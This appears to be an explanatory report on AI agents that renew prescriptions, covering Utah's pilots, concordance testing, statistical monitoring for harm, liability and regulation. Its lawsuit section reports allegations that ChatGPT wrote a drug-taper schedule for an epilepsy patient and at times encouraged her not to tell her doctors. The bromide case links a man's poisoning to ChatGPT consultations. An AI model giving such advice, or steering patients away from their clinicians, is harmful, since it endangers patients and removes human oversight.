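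The FAQ requires two independent Utah physicians to approve every prescription in the first stage. To advance, the company must show at least 95% concordance and no missed hard stops. In the second stage, prescriptions go out immediately and a physician reviews them weekly. In the third, physicians check at least 10% each month, plus every case with a reported adverse event or a clinical disagreement. Every prescription carries a physician's name, including those no physician has read.

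HealthDay reports that the second stage covers 400 patients, while Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, puts the number at about 500 in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. At exactly 95% concordance, about 20 of 400 patients would get a prescription that a physician later disagreed with. That seems tolerable for an acne cream but would be much harder to defend for heart medicines.

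Nolla must report any severe adverse event or critical system failure in the pilot within 24 hours, and the agent then goes back to full physician review. Patients can talk to a physician for free at any hour. A physician chosen by the licensing board oversees the reviews, which partly addresses the concern about reviewers who depend on the company.

Nolla's only evidence from before the launch is its own claims. Fadul told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases, and NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports that its system agreed with doctors in more than 96% of cases in internal tests. The 96% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how the company chose the cases and whether the doctors had seen the system's answer.

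### Testing the gates

Passing a concordance threshold establishes the true agreement rate only approximately. For each threshold, the table shows the worst passing result and its 95% confidence interval, the range of true agreement rates compatible with that result.

| Threshold | Worst passing result | Range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nolla, at least 95% of 100 | 95 of 100 | 89% to 98% |
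| Legion, over 98% of 250 | 246 of 250 | 96% to 99.6% |
| Legion, over 99% of 1,000 | 991 of 1,000 | 98.3% to 99.6% |

An agent with a true rate of 92% would pass Nolla's test 18% of the time, and one with a true rate of exactly 95% would fail it 38% of the time. The FAQ calls for results from "hundreds of cases", but Nolla's first stage has only 100 patients. More cases before the first relaxation would give a more precise estimate of the agent's true rate. Legion's thresholds are much stricter, which makes sense because a mistake with an antidepressant can do more harm than one with an acne cream. Doctronic's reported rate of 91% would fall below all three thresholds.

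Even a precisely measured concordance rate doesn't show that the decisions were right. The physicians see the same photographs and questionnaire as the agent, so if another skin condition looks like acne in a photograph, the physicians and the agent may make the same mistake. In some disagreements, the physician may be wrong.

An agent that ignores the patient can still have a high agreement rate with physicians. If physicians would approve a standard cream for 96 of 100 patients, an agent that prescribed it to everyone would score 96% and pass, even if the other four patients were the pregnant ones.

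The rule against missed hard stops is meant to catch such an agent, but it works only if enough patients trigger a hard stop. If 1% of patients do, there is a 37% chance that the first 100 include none, in which case the company passes without the agent being tested on one. If three patients trigger a hard stop and the agent catches all three, its true miss rate could still be as high as 63%, by the calculation used for any clean record. To rule out a miss rate above 5%, the agent would have to catch 59 in a row, which would take about 2,000 patients if 3% of them trigger a hard stop.

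Simulated patients are a better way to test this. A company can run hundreds of invented cases for each exclusion in an afternoon, and the state could ask how many of Nolla's 10,000 test cases tested exclusions. Such cases show whether the software stops when a patient says she is pregnant, but not how many real patients will fail to mention a pregnancy or not yet know about it. Neither the agent nor the reviewers would detect those pregnancies, so the company would record no missed hard stop. Nolla's weekly check-ins could find some of them if the app asks about pregnancy again. The check-ins could also show whether the acne improved, which is a more direct measure of correctness than a physician's agreement.

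If the two physicians each chose a treatment before seeing the agent's, the state could compare how often the agent agrees with a physician to how often the physicians agree with each other. If the physicians agreed with each other in 90% of cases, an agent that agreed with them in 88% would fail the 95% threshold even though it agreed with them about as often as they agreed with each other. At two minutes a case, both physicians could review all 100 patients in less than seven hours of combined work, so having them choose independently would add little to the cost.

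## Detecting harm after release

Once physicians stop reviewing every decision, a company learns that its agent has hurt someone only if a person reports the injury or the company looks for it. For example, an agent might tell a woman with heartburn to take an antacid, and two days later she is hospitalized with a heart attack. The cardiologist has no reason to ask what an app told her, and she may never connect the two events herself because the advice sounded sensible. The conversation stays on the company's servers and looks like any other heartburn consultation. With a missed cancer, a year could pass between the advice and the diagnosis. The company's own figures would not distinguish either patient from one who recovered.

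### The bromide case

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. At first he reported taking no medicines or supplements. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and the doctors put him on an involuntary psychiatric hold. Laboratory results pointed to bromide, a salt once common in sedatives, and his level was more than 200 times the upper limit of normal. He could explain the cause only after he improved. He said he had wanted to remove chloride, a part of table salt, from his diet and, after consulting ChatGPT, had spent three months using sodium bromide from the internet instead.

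The bromide clearly made the man ill, but ChatGPT's part is much less certain because the doctors never saw the conversation. He had read there that bromide can replace chloride, though the doctors thought this probably referred to other uses, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. Digital Trends nevertheless reported as fact that ChatGPT had told the man to swap table salt for sodium bromide. When Live Science asked OpenAI about the case, a spokesperson pointed to the company's terms, which say that its services are not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

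DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026) use this case in a Nature Health perspective article, *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, to argue that harm from AI health advice is hard to see because of how the services work. A clinician's advice is recorded in a chart and a harmful drug generates reports to a regulator, but only the user and the company can see the record of a chatbot's advice. A fluent wrong answer also gives the user no reason to complain. People with limited health literacy or no regular doctor are among the most exposed to such advice, and also the least likely to receive follow-up care where someone might notice the harm.

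DeVerna and colleagues want users to have the right to access their own health conversations so that they can show them to a clinician. They want companies to disclose harmful exchanges, including those the companies flag internally, so that someone can collect and investigate them like drug side effects. Independent researchers would have continuing access to the systems in use, in every language they serve. They also propose that companies answer health questions only from sources vetted by medical societies, that platforms label synthetic health content, and that malpractice liability extend to chatbots.

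The article has no new data, so it can't show how much harm goes unseen. A right of access would also have done little for the man with bromide poisoning while he was too ill to say what he had been eating. Collecting reports is more promising, because many small cases can reveal a pattern that no single doctor would see. But as DeVerna and colleagues point out, a company that reports on itself decides what counts as harm. Reiter (2026), in *AI in Healthcare*, similarly complains that only vendors get usage data, which they treat as commercially sensitive. He wants governments to make vendors report safety problems.

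### What to record and whom to follow up

A company that prescribes is better placed to detect harm than the provider of a general chatbot because it knows who its patients are. Its log should store each transcript with the findings, the advice, any order, and the exact versions of the model, instructions, rules and drug list. Otherwise an investigator can't tell which version caused a mistake. *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models* has templates for logging prompts and versions and for reporting incidents and near misses. A near miss might be a pharmacist refusing an unsafe prescription.

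The log should also include what happens to patients afterwards, whether or not the agent seems to be at fault. Drug safety specialists distinguish adverse events from adverse drug reactions. According to *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, an adverse event is anything untoward that happens around the time of treatment, while an adverse drug reaction requires a reasonable suspicion that the drug caused it. If staff logged only the events they blamed on the agent, they might never log a heart attack that happened two days after it gave advice about indigestion.

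The company can message patients after two days and again after a month, but patients in intensive care won't answer. To find them, someone has to match the agent's users with hospital and death records. Preferably an outside body would do this, because it can keep the medical details from the company. The matching is easier in England, where each patient has a single NHS number. American records are scattered among hospitals and insurers, so a search there will miss some people.

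Counting hospital admissions may not be enough to detect an agent's mistakes. Suppose the agent tells 8,000 people a month to stay at home, and 40 of them would normally go into hospital within a week for unrelated reasons. If the agent's mistakes add eight more, the total is 48. Even without those mistakes, chance would bring the total to 48 or more in about one month in eight, so it wouldn't stand out. Reading the 48 patients' transcripts could still reveal the eight mistakes.

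Clinicians should read every transcript that precedes an emergency admission, a death or a complaint, plus a random sample of the rest. The random sample shows what the other checks miss, but the company has to weight it correctly. Suppose the checks flag 500 of 10,000 conversations, and clinicians read them all and find 40 serious errors. They also read one in twenty of the other 9,500, or 475, and find one more. That one error represents about 20 in the unflagged conversations, so the estimated total is about 60 serious errors.

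estimated serious errors = 40 + (1 × 20) = 60 in 10,000, or 0.6%

Dividing the 41 errors by the 975 transcripts read would give an error rate of 4.2%, seven times too high. The estimate of 60 is rough because the random sample contained only one error, so the unflagged conversations could contain anywhere from almost none to more than 100.

### Deciding whether the agent caused the harm

Clinicians who don't work for the company should judge whether the agent caused the harm. For the woman with the heart attack, they need to decide whether the agent made a mistake, whether she acted on its advice, and whether going to hospital sooner would have helped. People who know how a case ended tend to think the mistake was obvious. Reviewers should therefore judge the transcript before they learn the outcome, and the company should mix in transcripts from patients who came to no harm.

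The company also needs to decide before release which events will make it suspend the agent. For a prescribing agent, the rules might be:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| A death or severe injury that the agent may have caused | Clinicians approve every order for that drug or complaint again, from the same day |
| The agent prescribes despite a hard stop | The company suspends prescribing until it has found the cause |
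| A statistical alarm after an update | The company restores the previous version and clinicians reread recent transcripts |
| The log or the link to hospital records fails | Clinicians approve every order until it works again |

The last rule matters because a broken monitoring system can show no reports of harm, just as a working one would if the agent were safe. Suspending the agent can also harm patients, so clinicians have to be ready to take over prescription renewals. Restoring an older version won't correct faulty prescriptions that patients already have, so the company also has to contact those patients.

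### How long an alarm takes

Suppose an agent makes 1 serious error per 1,000 conversations, and an update raises this to 3. If the company ran an ordinary significance test every day, it would get many false alarms, because each day gives chance another opportunity to produce an unusual result. The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, allows continuous checking. It keeps a score of how much better the higher rate explains the results than the lower one:

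score = 3^(serious errors) × 0.998^(other conversations)

The score starts at 1 when the update goes live. Each serious error triples it, because such an error is three times as likely at the higher rate. Every other conversation lowers it slightly (0.997 ÷ 0.999 ≈ 0.998). An alarm sounds when the score reaches 20, which happens if the errors accumulate this fast:

| Serious errors since the update | Alarm if they occur within about |
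|---|---|
| 3 | 150 conversations |
| 4 | 700 conversations |
| 5 | 1,250 conversations |
| 6 | 1,800 conversations |
| 8 | 2,900 conversations |

If the update changed nothing, the chance of a false alarm is below 5% however long the test runs, and about 3.5% with these rates. If the error rate has risen to 3 per 1,000, the alarm comes after about 2,600 conversations on average. It comes within 1,800 about half the time, but takes more than 5,000 about one time in eight. At 10,000 conversations a month, 2,600 conversations take eight days and include about eight serious errors.

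This assumes that someone recognises every serious error immediately. If clinicians read a random 10% of conversations, the alarm goes off after about 26,000 conversations, when almost 80 serious errors have occurred. If they read 5%, the minimum Doctronic's agreement allows in its final phase, the alarm goes off after more than five months at this volume, when nearly 160 have occurred.

An automated grader could read every conversation, but with 95% sensitivity and specificity, as in the earlier example, it would flag 5.1% of conversations before the update and 5.3% after. A sequential test on the flags alone would need about 90,000 conversations to detect the change. If clinicians checked every flag, roughly 500 transcripts a month, detection would take little longer than with the ideal test. For errors that show up only in hospital records three months later, another 30,000 conversations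 would take place before the evidence began to arrive.

The test is also slow to detect a rise in the error rate that starts long after the update, for example because a supplier changes the model without telling anyone. After 10,000 conversations at the old rate, the score would be around 0.0001 and would have to recover from there. A variant called CUSUM solves this by never letting the score fall below 1. It will eventually give a false alarm even if nothing changes, so it needs a higher threshold. With a threshold of 200, it gives a false alarm about once in 300,000 conversations and detects the rise after about 3,600.

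### When the agent changes

Monitoring catches a bad update only after patients have used it. Replacing the agent's model, as happened to AMIE halfway through its clinic study, may change the questions it asks, and an instruction to be briefer may make it skip a question about breathlessness. Adding to the list of drugs an agent can renew may also invalidate earlier safety evidence, even if the software hasn't changed. For example, methotrexate, a drug for arthritis, is safe for many people once a week but can kill if they take it every day, and tests on blood-pressure tablets don't cover that hazard.

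Before release, developers can run regression tests, which repeat their permanent set of simulated cases on the new version. These tests reveal large, repeatable faults, but they cannot reliably detect a rise from 1 to 3 errors per 1,000 conversations unless the set is very large. In a test of 1,000 conversations, a version that averages 3 errors would make one or none about a fifth of the time, and a version that averages 1 error would make three or more about 8% of the time.

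It makes sense to give the update to a small share of patients first. The sequential test still needs about 2,600 conversations with the new version, so it takes longer to reach a result. But if the evidence arrives months late, far fewer patients will have used a faulty version by then.

Makers of medical devices in the United States normally need the Food and Drug Administration's permission to make a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. They can get that permission in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Under the agency's guidance for AI devices, first finalised in December 2024, the plan should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan.

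For the indigestion agent, a plan might allow a newer model if it follows every hard stop in testing and misses no more emergencies than the current one. Extending the agent to headaches would probably need a new application, because it changes what the agent is for. A start-up that rents its language model can't describe the supplier's next model in advance. It can set conditions that any replacement must meet, but this works only if the supplier lets it keep the old version until testing is complete.

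These plans apply only to products that the agency authorises as devices. The Alberta Medical Association points out that ChatGPT Health is outside the agency's jurisdiction and has no post-market surveillance.

### Where reports go now

American device manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused, usually within 30 days of learning about them. The Food and Drug Administration publishes these reports in a database called MAUDE, and patients and doctors can also submit reports. Britain's medicines regulator collects similar reports through its Yellow Card scheme, and NHS staff in England can record incidents in a national service called Learn from Patient Safety Events. All these systems depend on someone suspecting the product. They also don't record how often a product is used, so ten reports could come from a thousand conversations or ten million.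 Utah's monthly reports are more useful here because they include the number of renewals.

ECRI, an American patient safety organisation, ranked the misuse of AI chatbots first on its 2026 list of health technology hazards (*Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards*). Risks from AI also topped the 2025 list, and poor governance of AI came fifth in 2024, according to Healthcare Dive. ECRI chooses the hazards using incident investigations, reporting databases and its own tests (*Examining the Greatest Health Technology Threats of 2026*). The ranking reflects expert judgment about priorities and doesn't measure how many people chatbots have hurt. According to the Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI's list of health technology hazards for 2026*, ECRI tested only general chatbots and left out health products such as ChatGPT Health, so the ranking is also weak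 evidence about agents built for health care.

Counts of entries in public incident databases can also be misleading because some entries are based on scientific papers. In the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, the entry *AI Chatbots Found to Give Inaccurate and Risky Health Advice* (2026) classifies the Oxford study by Bean and colleagues as an incident involving injury or harm to people, although its participants were only imagining an illness. Another entry, *AI Chatbots Spread Dangerous Medical Misinformation* (2026), is also based on published research.

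*Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* reviews psychiatric harms reported in the media. Media reports can reveal new kinds of harm, but they favour dramatic stories. Another review, *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, found a lack of direct evidence on whether wrong AI advice leads to delayed treatment, hospital stays or deaths. None of the studies it covers establishes how often such harm happens.

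## Who is accountable when no clinician made the decision

After an agent has harmed a patient, people may ask who is accountable and mean any of four things:

1. Who had the authority to act?
2. Who must explain the decision?
3. Who compensates the patient?
4. Who can stop the system before it harms someone else?

When a doctor writes a prescription, the answer to all four questions is mostly the doctor, but when an agent prescribes, each answer can be a different party. For Doctronic's renewals in Utah, the authority comes from a state waiver and the reasons are in the company's logs. The company or its insurer would probably pay a successful claim, and the state's AI office can cancel the pilot. The Medical Licensing Board, most of whose members are physicians, can't stop it. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes the board's role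 as advisory.

### One prescription under three kinds of review

Suppose a man taking apixaban asks an agent to renew it. A week earlier, the supplier of the underlying language model updated it, and since then the agent has sometimes skipped its question about painkillers. The man takes supermarket ibuprofen. The agent renews the apixaban, and ten days later he is in hospital with a bleeding stomach. The part each party played depends on the kind of review:

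| | Approval before release | Review afterwards | Review of a 5% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | Changed the model | Changed the model | Changed the model |
| Developer | Released an agent that could skip the question | Also let it send the order | Also let it send the order |
| Clinic | Set the reviewers' workload | Also set how soon they read each case | Also set how many cases they read |
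| Named prescriber | Approved the renewal | Could have warned him, if the review came in time | Probably never saw the case |
| Pharmacist | Second licensed person to see the order | First licensed person to see it | Probably the only one |

The supplier and the developer did much the same thing in all three columns, but the physician made a decision in the first and only lent a name in the last. In the last column, the pharmacist had no record of the ibuprofen, and there is a 95% chance that no other licensed person saw the renewal.

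### Malpractice claims

Reason reports that Alan Smith, who chairs Utah's medical board, has asked who would be liable for a harmful refill. It could be the physician. To win a malpractice case, a patient has to show that a professional owed him care, fell below the standard of a reasonably competent colleague, and injured him as a result. A physician who approved the apixaban renewal owed the man care. Whether she was careless depends on what a competent reviewer would have noticed, and few doctors have done this kind of review long enough to set a standard.

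A physician can be formally accountable for a case she never saw. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in its FAQ that every prescription in the pilots is issued under a physician's licence, and that the licensing standards for these physicians haven't changed. But in its agreement with Doctronic, the office agreed not to discipline providers under several of those standards if they rely on the agent, have no direct contact with the patient and act only as the named prescriber.

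Patients can still sue despite that promise, because the agreement preserves their legal remedies. A patient's lawyer could argue that a physician is careless to put their name on prescriptions nobody reads. The physician could reply that the state approved the arrangement. No court appears to have decided such a case.

Causation is a further obstacle, since some people on apixaban bleed without taking ibuprofen. The chance that the combination caused a particular bleed is roughly

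(risk with both drugs − risk with apixaban alone) ÷ risk with both drugs

If 18 in 1,000 such patients bleed on both drugs and 10 in 1,000 on apixaban alone, the chance that the combination caused a given patient's bleed is 8 ÷ 18, or 44%. Civil courts usually require more than 50%. On these invented figures alone, every patient could lose, although the combination caused almost half of the bleeds. Other evidence about a patient can change that chance, and some American states compensate patients for a lost chance of a better outcome.

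### Product liability claims

Under product liability, the maker of a defective product may have to pay for the injuries it causes even if the maker was careful. This approach suits an agent that acts alone because the patient doesn't need to find a clinician who made a mistake. Matthew and Maria Raine apply it to a chatbot in their *First Amended Complaint* against OpenAI, part of a lawsuit over their son's suicide. They accuse the company of defective design and failure to warn, and plead each claim as both strict liability and negligence.

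Courts developed product liability rules for physical goods, and American courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. Companies may also argue that a chatbot's output is protected speech, or that they are immune under Section 230, a law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Semafor's *A new lawsuit against OpenAI could challenge rule protecting online content* (2025) reports that the judge in a Florida case against Character.ai wrote that the company's lawyers "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech". It also reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate hearing in 2023 that he didn't think Section 230 was the right framework.

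Even if the agent counts as a product, the patient has to show that it was defective. That may be difficult if the agent asks about painkillers 99.5% of the time, since it may do better than many doctors. In many states, the patient must also show that a safer design was feasible. That is easy here, because the developer could have used a fixed form to ask the question. It is much harder when the agent misjudged a vague symptom.

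The rules on warnings also depend on a doctor being involved. Makers of prescription drugs and devices can usually meet their duty to warn by warning the doctor, who is expected to tell the patient what matters. If no doctor reviews the case, nobody passes the warning on, and a court may expect the developer to warn the patient directly.

The model supplier may be the hardest to sue, because it made a general component and may not have known that a clinic was using it to renew prescriptions for blood thinners. If the supplier's contract caps what it owes the developer, the developer could have to pay for a fault it could neither see nor fix.

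### Clinicians as liability sinks

*Clinicians risk becoming "liability sinks" for artificial intelligence* (Lawton et al., 2024) argues that current practice puts too much of the blame on clinicians. A clinician who checks an AI system's recommendations can draw legal liability away from its developer, as a heat sink draws heat away from a machine. The clinician has little insight into how the system reached its answer and little practical control over it, but makes the final decision and so is the obvious person to sue.

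The argument is strong when review is fast. If an agent makes ten dangerous mistakes a month, as in the earlier example, reviewers who catch half of them still approve 60 dangerous prescriptions a year, each with a physician's name on it. The physicians may not control how many cases they have to read.

One objection is that liability gives reviewers a reason to read carefully. If physicians never have to answer for the prescriptions they approve, patients lose some of the protection that review is meant to provide. Physicians can also refuse to review at an unsafe speed. Another objection is that physicians often don't pay personally. In England, NHS hospitals normally pay for their staff's negligence, and Utah requires its pilot companies to carry insurance or insure themselves. But insurance doesn't prevent damage to a physician's reputation or the distress of having approved a prescription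 that hurt someone.

A reasonable compromise would hold reviewers responsible for what a careful person could have caught with the time and information they had, and the company responsible for the rest. Lawton and colleagues prefer to change the clinician's role, so that AI helps the clinician and patient weigh their options together instead of producing a recommendation for the clinician to check. That makes sense in a doctor's office but doesn't help with an agent designed to work without a clinician.

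### Malpractice duties for developers

DeVerna and colleagues propose extending malpractice liability to chatbots, which would shift responsibility towards the companies. A court would compare the agent's conduct with what a competent clinician would have done for the same patient. The lawyer for the man with the bleed could call a doctor to testify that anyone renewing apixaban should ask about painkillers, instead of having to find a fault in the software.

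This would also give developers a financial reason to prevent harm. The expected cost of compensation per renewal is

rate of compensated injuries × average compensation

If one renewal in 100,000 leads to a $500,000 payment, the cost is $5 per renewal, more than the $4 Doctronic charged at launch. At one in a million, it is 50 cents. The payment and the rates are invented, but an insurer would have to make the same calculation, and would want good safety data before offering a low price.

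Companies could respond by refusing to answer medical questions, which would protect them from lawsuits but could leave a woman with chest pain no better informed. It is also unclear what standard a general chatbot should meet when a user asks about a friend's rash during a conversation about holidays. A duty that begins when a system offers to assess or treat a particular person would avoid much of this problem, although a chatbot can move from general conversation to such an offer within a few messages.

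Malpractice liability could help some developers, because they could defend themselves by showing that a competent doctor might have made the same decision. That is not normally a complete defense to a product defect claim, so patients would be worse off if malpractice liability replaced product liability instead of adding to it.

### Who can authorise an agent in the United States

American states decide who may practise medicine, and state and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals. In *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, an Associated Press report carried by KSL, Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania says that Utah has in effect given a medical licence to something that isn't human. He doesn't oppose this in principle, but thinks AI systems should have to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors.

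According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, an agreement only changes how a rule applies to one product for a limited time, and doesn't license a company to practise a profession. It waives only administrative enforcement by the state and shields nobody from liability. Companies may not use their terms of service to broadly disclaim liability for medical harm. The state can end a pilot at any time and for any reason.

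This protects patients better than the phrase "regulatory waiver" suggests. However, the state takes on little of the risk, because the signed agreement requires Doctronic to cover any claims against the AI office and the licensing division that arise from the pilot. Utah's AI law also allows agreements to include restitution to users and civil fines, according to the National Law Review.

The American Medical Association has argued for more physician involvement, and its chief executive, John Whyte, warned that AI without physicians' input poses serious risks to "patients and physicians alike" (Straight Arrow News). Doctors have an interest in keeping this work, but they also have a fair complaint if companies use their licences while officials treat their board's advice as optional. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group without that interest, objected in a letter to the state that human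 review becomes intermittent as the pilots advance.

Doctronic told the board it remained focused on "safe, evidence-based expansion of routine care access", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic*. The company's executives consider their agent part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. They wouldn't tell the Associated Press whether they had sought permission from the FDA. If the agent practises medicine, it seems reasonable to hold it to a doctor's standard of care. A company that tells regulators its agent isn't a device may also have trouble arguing in court that malpractice law doesn't apply.

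The FDA regulates software intended to diagnose or treat disease as a medical device. Congress exempted some decision-support software in 2016, but only if it supports a health professional who can independently review the basis for its recommendations. In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its guidance on software that gives the professional a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. The exemption still doesn't cover software that advises patients directly. Doctronic might be able to argue that it qualifies for the exemption while a physician approves every renewal, but that argument gets weaker as physicians stop reviewing them.

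The FDA has nevertheless signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in Utah, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). This is an enforcement decision that the FDA could reverse, not a finding that the AI agent is safe.

Millionard's *Congressional bill proposes AI-powered drug prescribing under state and federal oversight* reports that a bill in Congress would let AI systems prescribe if both the state and the FDA approved. Requiring both approvals would settle who can authorise an agent, but not who is liable for its mistakes. FDA approval could also make it harder to sue. Under a 2008 Supreme Court ruling, patients often can't bring state-law claims over devices that have passed the agency's most demanding review, although most AI devices take easier routes. Utah's dispute may recur elsewhere. Hooper Lundy & Bookman's *Utah Medical Board Challenges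 State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026) lists Arizona, Delaware and Texas as states with similar programmes and unsettled authority over clinical AI.

### Europe and Britain

In the European Union, software intended for diagnosis or treatment is a medical device, and an outside body must assess most such products before sale. The risk class rises with the harm a wrong decision could do. An agent that tells people whether their chest pain needs urgent care would probably be in a high class.

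The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight and automatic logs. The EU has postponed these duties until August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Device law applies to such agents in the meantime.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which expressly covers software and AI systems, will make it easier for patients to claim compensation for harm from products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A patient still has to prove a defect, an injury and a link between them, but a court can order the company to disclose evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if it is likely but the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. Makers of defective components, possibly including the model supplier, can also be liable. Developers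 remain responsible for defects caused by updates under their control.

Advice may be harder to sue over than actions. In 2021, the EU's highest court considered a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A reader who did so had a painful skin reaction, but the court held that wrong health advice in a newspaper didn't make the paper a defective product. A chatbot company could try the same argument under the new directive, though it would be much less convincing for an agent that sends a prescription to a pharmacy.

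Britain allows only certain professionals to prescribe, and it has no equivalent of Utah's waiver for prescribing agents. The medicines regulator, the MHRA, runs a programme called the AI Airlock, in which companies test AI devices under supervision. In September 2025, it set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare. The commission asked for evidence on how to divide responsibility among regulators, companies, healthcare organisations and individuals. Separately, the Law Commission is reviewing product liability law, which dates from 1987 and leaves the status of software unclear.

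### The epilepsy lawsuit

On 27 October 2026, the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with severe epilepsy, sued OpenAI and Altman over her death. They accuse the company of negligence, defective design and practising medicine without a licence, according to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*. No court has ruled on their allegations.

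Wan took 400 milligrams a day of lamotrigine, an anti-seizure drug, and worried that it was affecting her speech in job interviews. In January 2026, she asked ChatGPT about taking less. Her parents allege that the model, GPT-4o, wrote a schedule that cut her dose to zero in about 25 days, and at times encouraged her not to tell her doctors. Hindustan Times' *Woman dies after ChatGPT allegedly advised her to reduce epilepsy medication* reports that The New York Times reviewed her chat logs and found that she raised concerns about the reduction at least 158 times. ChatGPT sometimes told her to talk to a medical professional, but often didn't. She died around 12 February, and the medical examiner recorded the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy.

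OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking". It said that the model was an older version no longer available, that newer versions are better at recognising when someone may need urgent attention, and that ChatGPT is not a substitute for medical care.

Her parents will have to prove that ChatGPT caused her death. A test after she died found very little lamotrigine in her blood, which fits their account, but some people who take their medicine also die suddenly from epilepsy. IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* points out that the medical findings don't establish that ChatGPT caused her death, and that the chatbot had at first recommended medical supervision.

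The complaint also makes an unusual argument from OpenAI's published rules for its models, which treat the refusal to reproduce copyrighted text as a limit that users can't override but give the guidance on regulated medical advice lower authority. The family argues this shows OpenAI knew how to build the protection Wan needed, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. This could help show that a safer design was feasible. But a ban on all advice about prescriptions would also stop a chatbot from warning people not to quit these drugs suddenly. A narrower rule against writing schedules for stopping them would be easier to defend.

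IBTimes UK reports that Wan's case joins a group of lawsuits against OpenAI, which a California Superior Court judge coordinated in February in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Another family alleges that ChatGPT's advice about drugs led to their son's fatal overdose. A statement in Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose* calls for OpenAI to pause ChatGPT Health until independent testing shows it is safe. OpenAI gave Bloomberg Law much the same response as in the Wan case (*OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*).

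These suits concern a general chatbot, so they aren't evidence of how authorised services perform. Doctronic's agent may not change a dose, and if it did, the state could end the pilot. No state had authorised ChatGPT to manage Wan's epilepsy, so there was no agreement to cancel and no named physician. Advice to stop a drug also creates no order for a pharmacist to question. That leaves the company, a regulator or a court to stop such advice. Eight states have sued over alleged harm to ChatGPT users, according to a Reuters report cited in Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026).

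### Records an investigation needs

In the apixaban case, an investigator would need records from several organisations:

| Question | Record | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent ask about painkillers? | The full conversation, including any forms as the patient saw them | Developer |
| What did it know about his medicines? | The prescription network's reply at that moment | Developer |
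| What had changed? | Dates of updates, with the test results for each | Model supplier and developer |
| What did the reviewer see? | A copy of the screen, the time spent and any edits | Clinic |
| Did the pharmacist object? | Messages to the clinic and the replies | Pharmacy and clinic |
| Did the company already know of the fault? | Earlier complaints, near misses and audit results | Developer and regulator |

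A model's explanation of why it skipped the question can't replace these records, because the explanation may be unrelated to what happened. Rerunning the conversation many times on the stored version is more informative. If the agent skips the question in 60 of 200 runs with the updated model and 2 of 200 with the old one, the update very probably caused the problem. This works only if someone has kept both versions. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, a day after Wan's estimated death, so outsiders can't repeat her conversations there.

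The patient may sue the company that holds most of the evidence. To show that nobody has altered a record, the company can calculate a short code from it and deposit the code with an outside body on the same day. Any later change to the record would produce a different code.

In its proposal, Doctronic commits to logging every decision point, which is a good start. But the signed agreement exempts the agent from the telehealth rule requiring providers to create and keep medical records and make them available to patients. Federal privacy law may still give patients access to records the company holds. A court can also order disclosure, but a patient needs to see what happened before deciding whether to sue.

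The company also says it will store patient data only as long as care and quality assurance require. Utah patients generally have two years to sue after discovering an injury, and up to four years from the event, so the logs should be kept for at least four years. The AI Act's six-month minimum for logs would be far too short for a missed cancer. Outside auditors in Utah see decision logs without patients' names, which is enough to find a pattern of skipped questions. But somebody has to keep a secure key that links the logs to names, so that a conversation can be matched to a patient in hospital.
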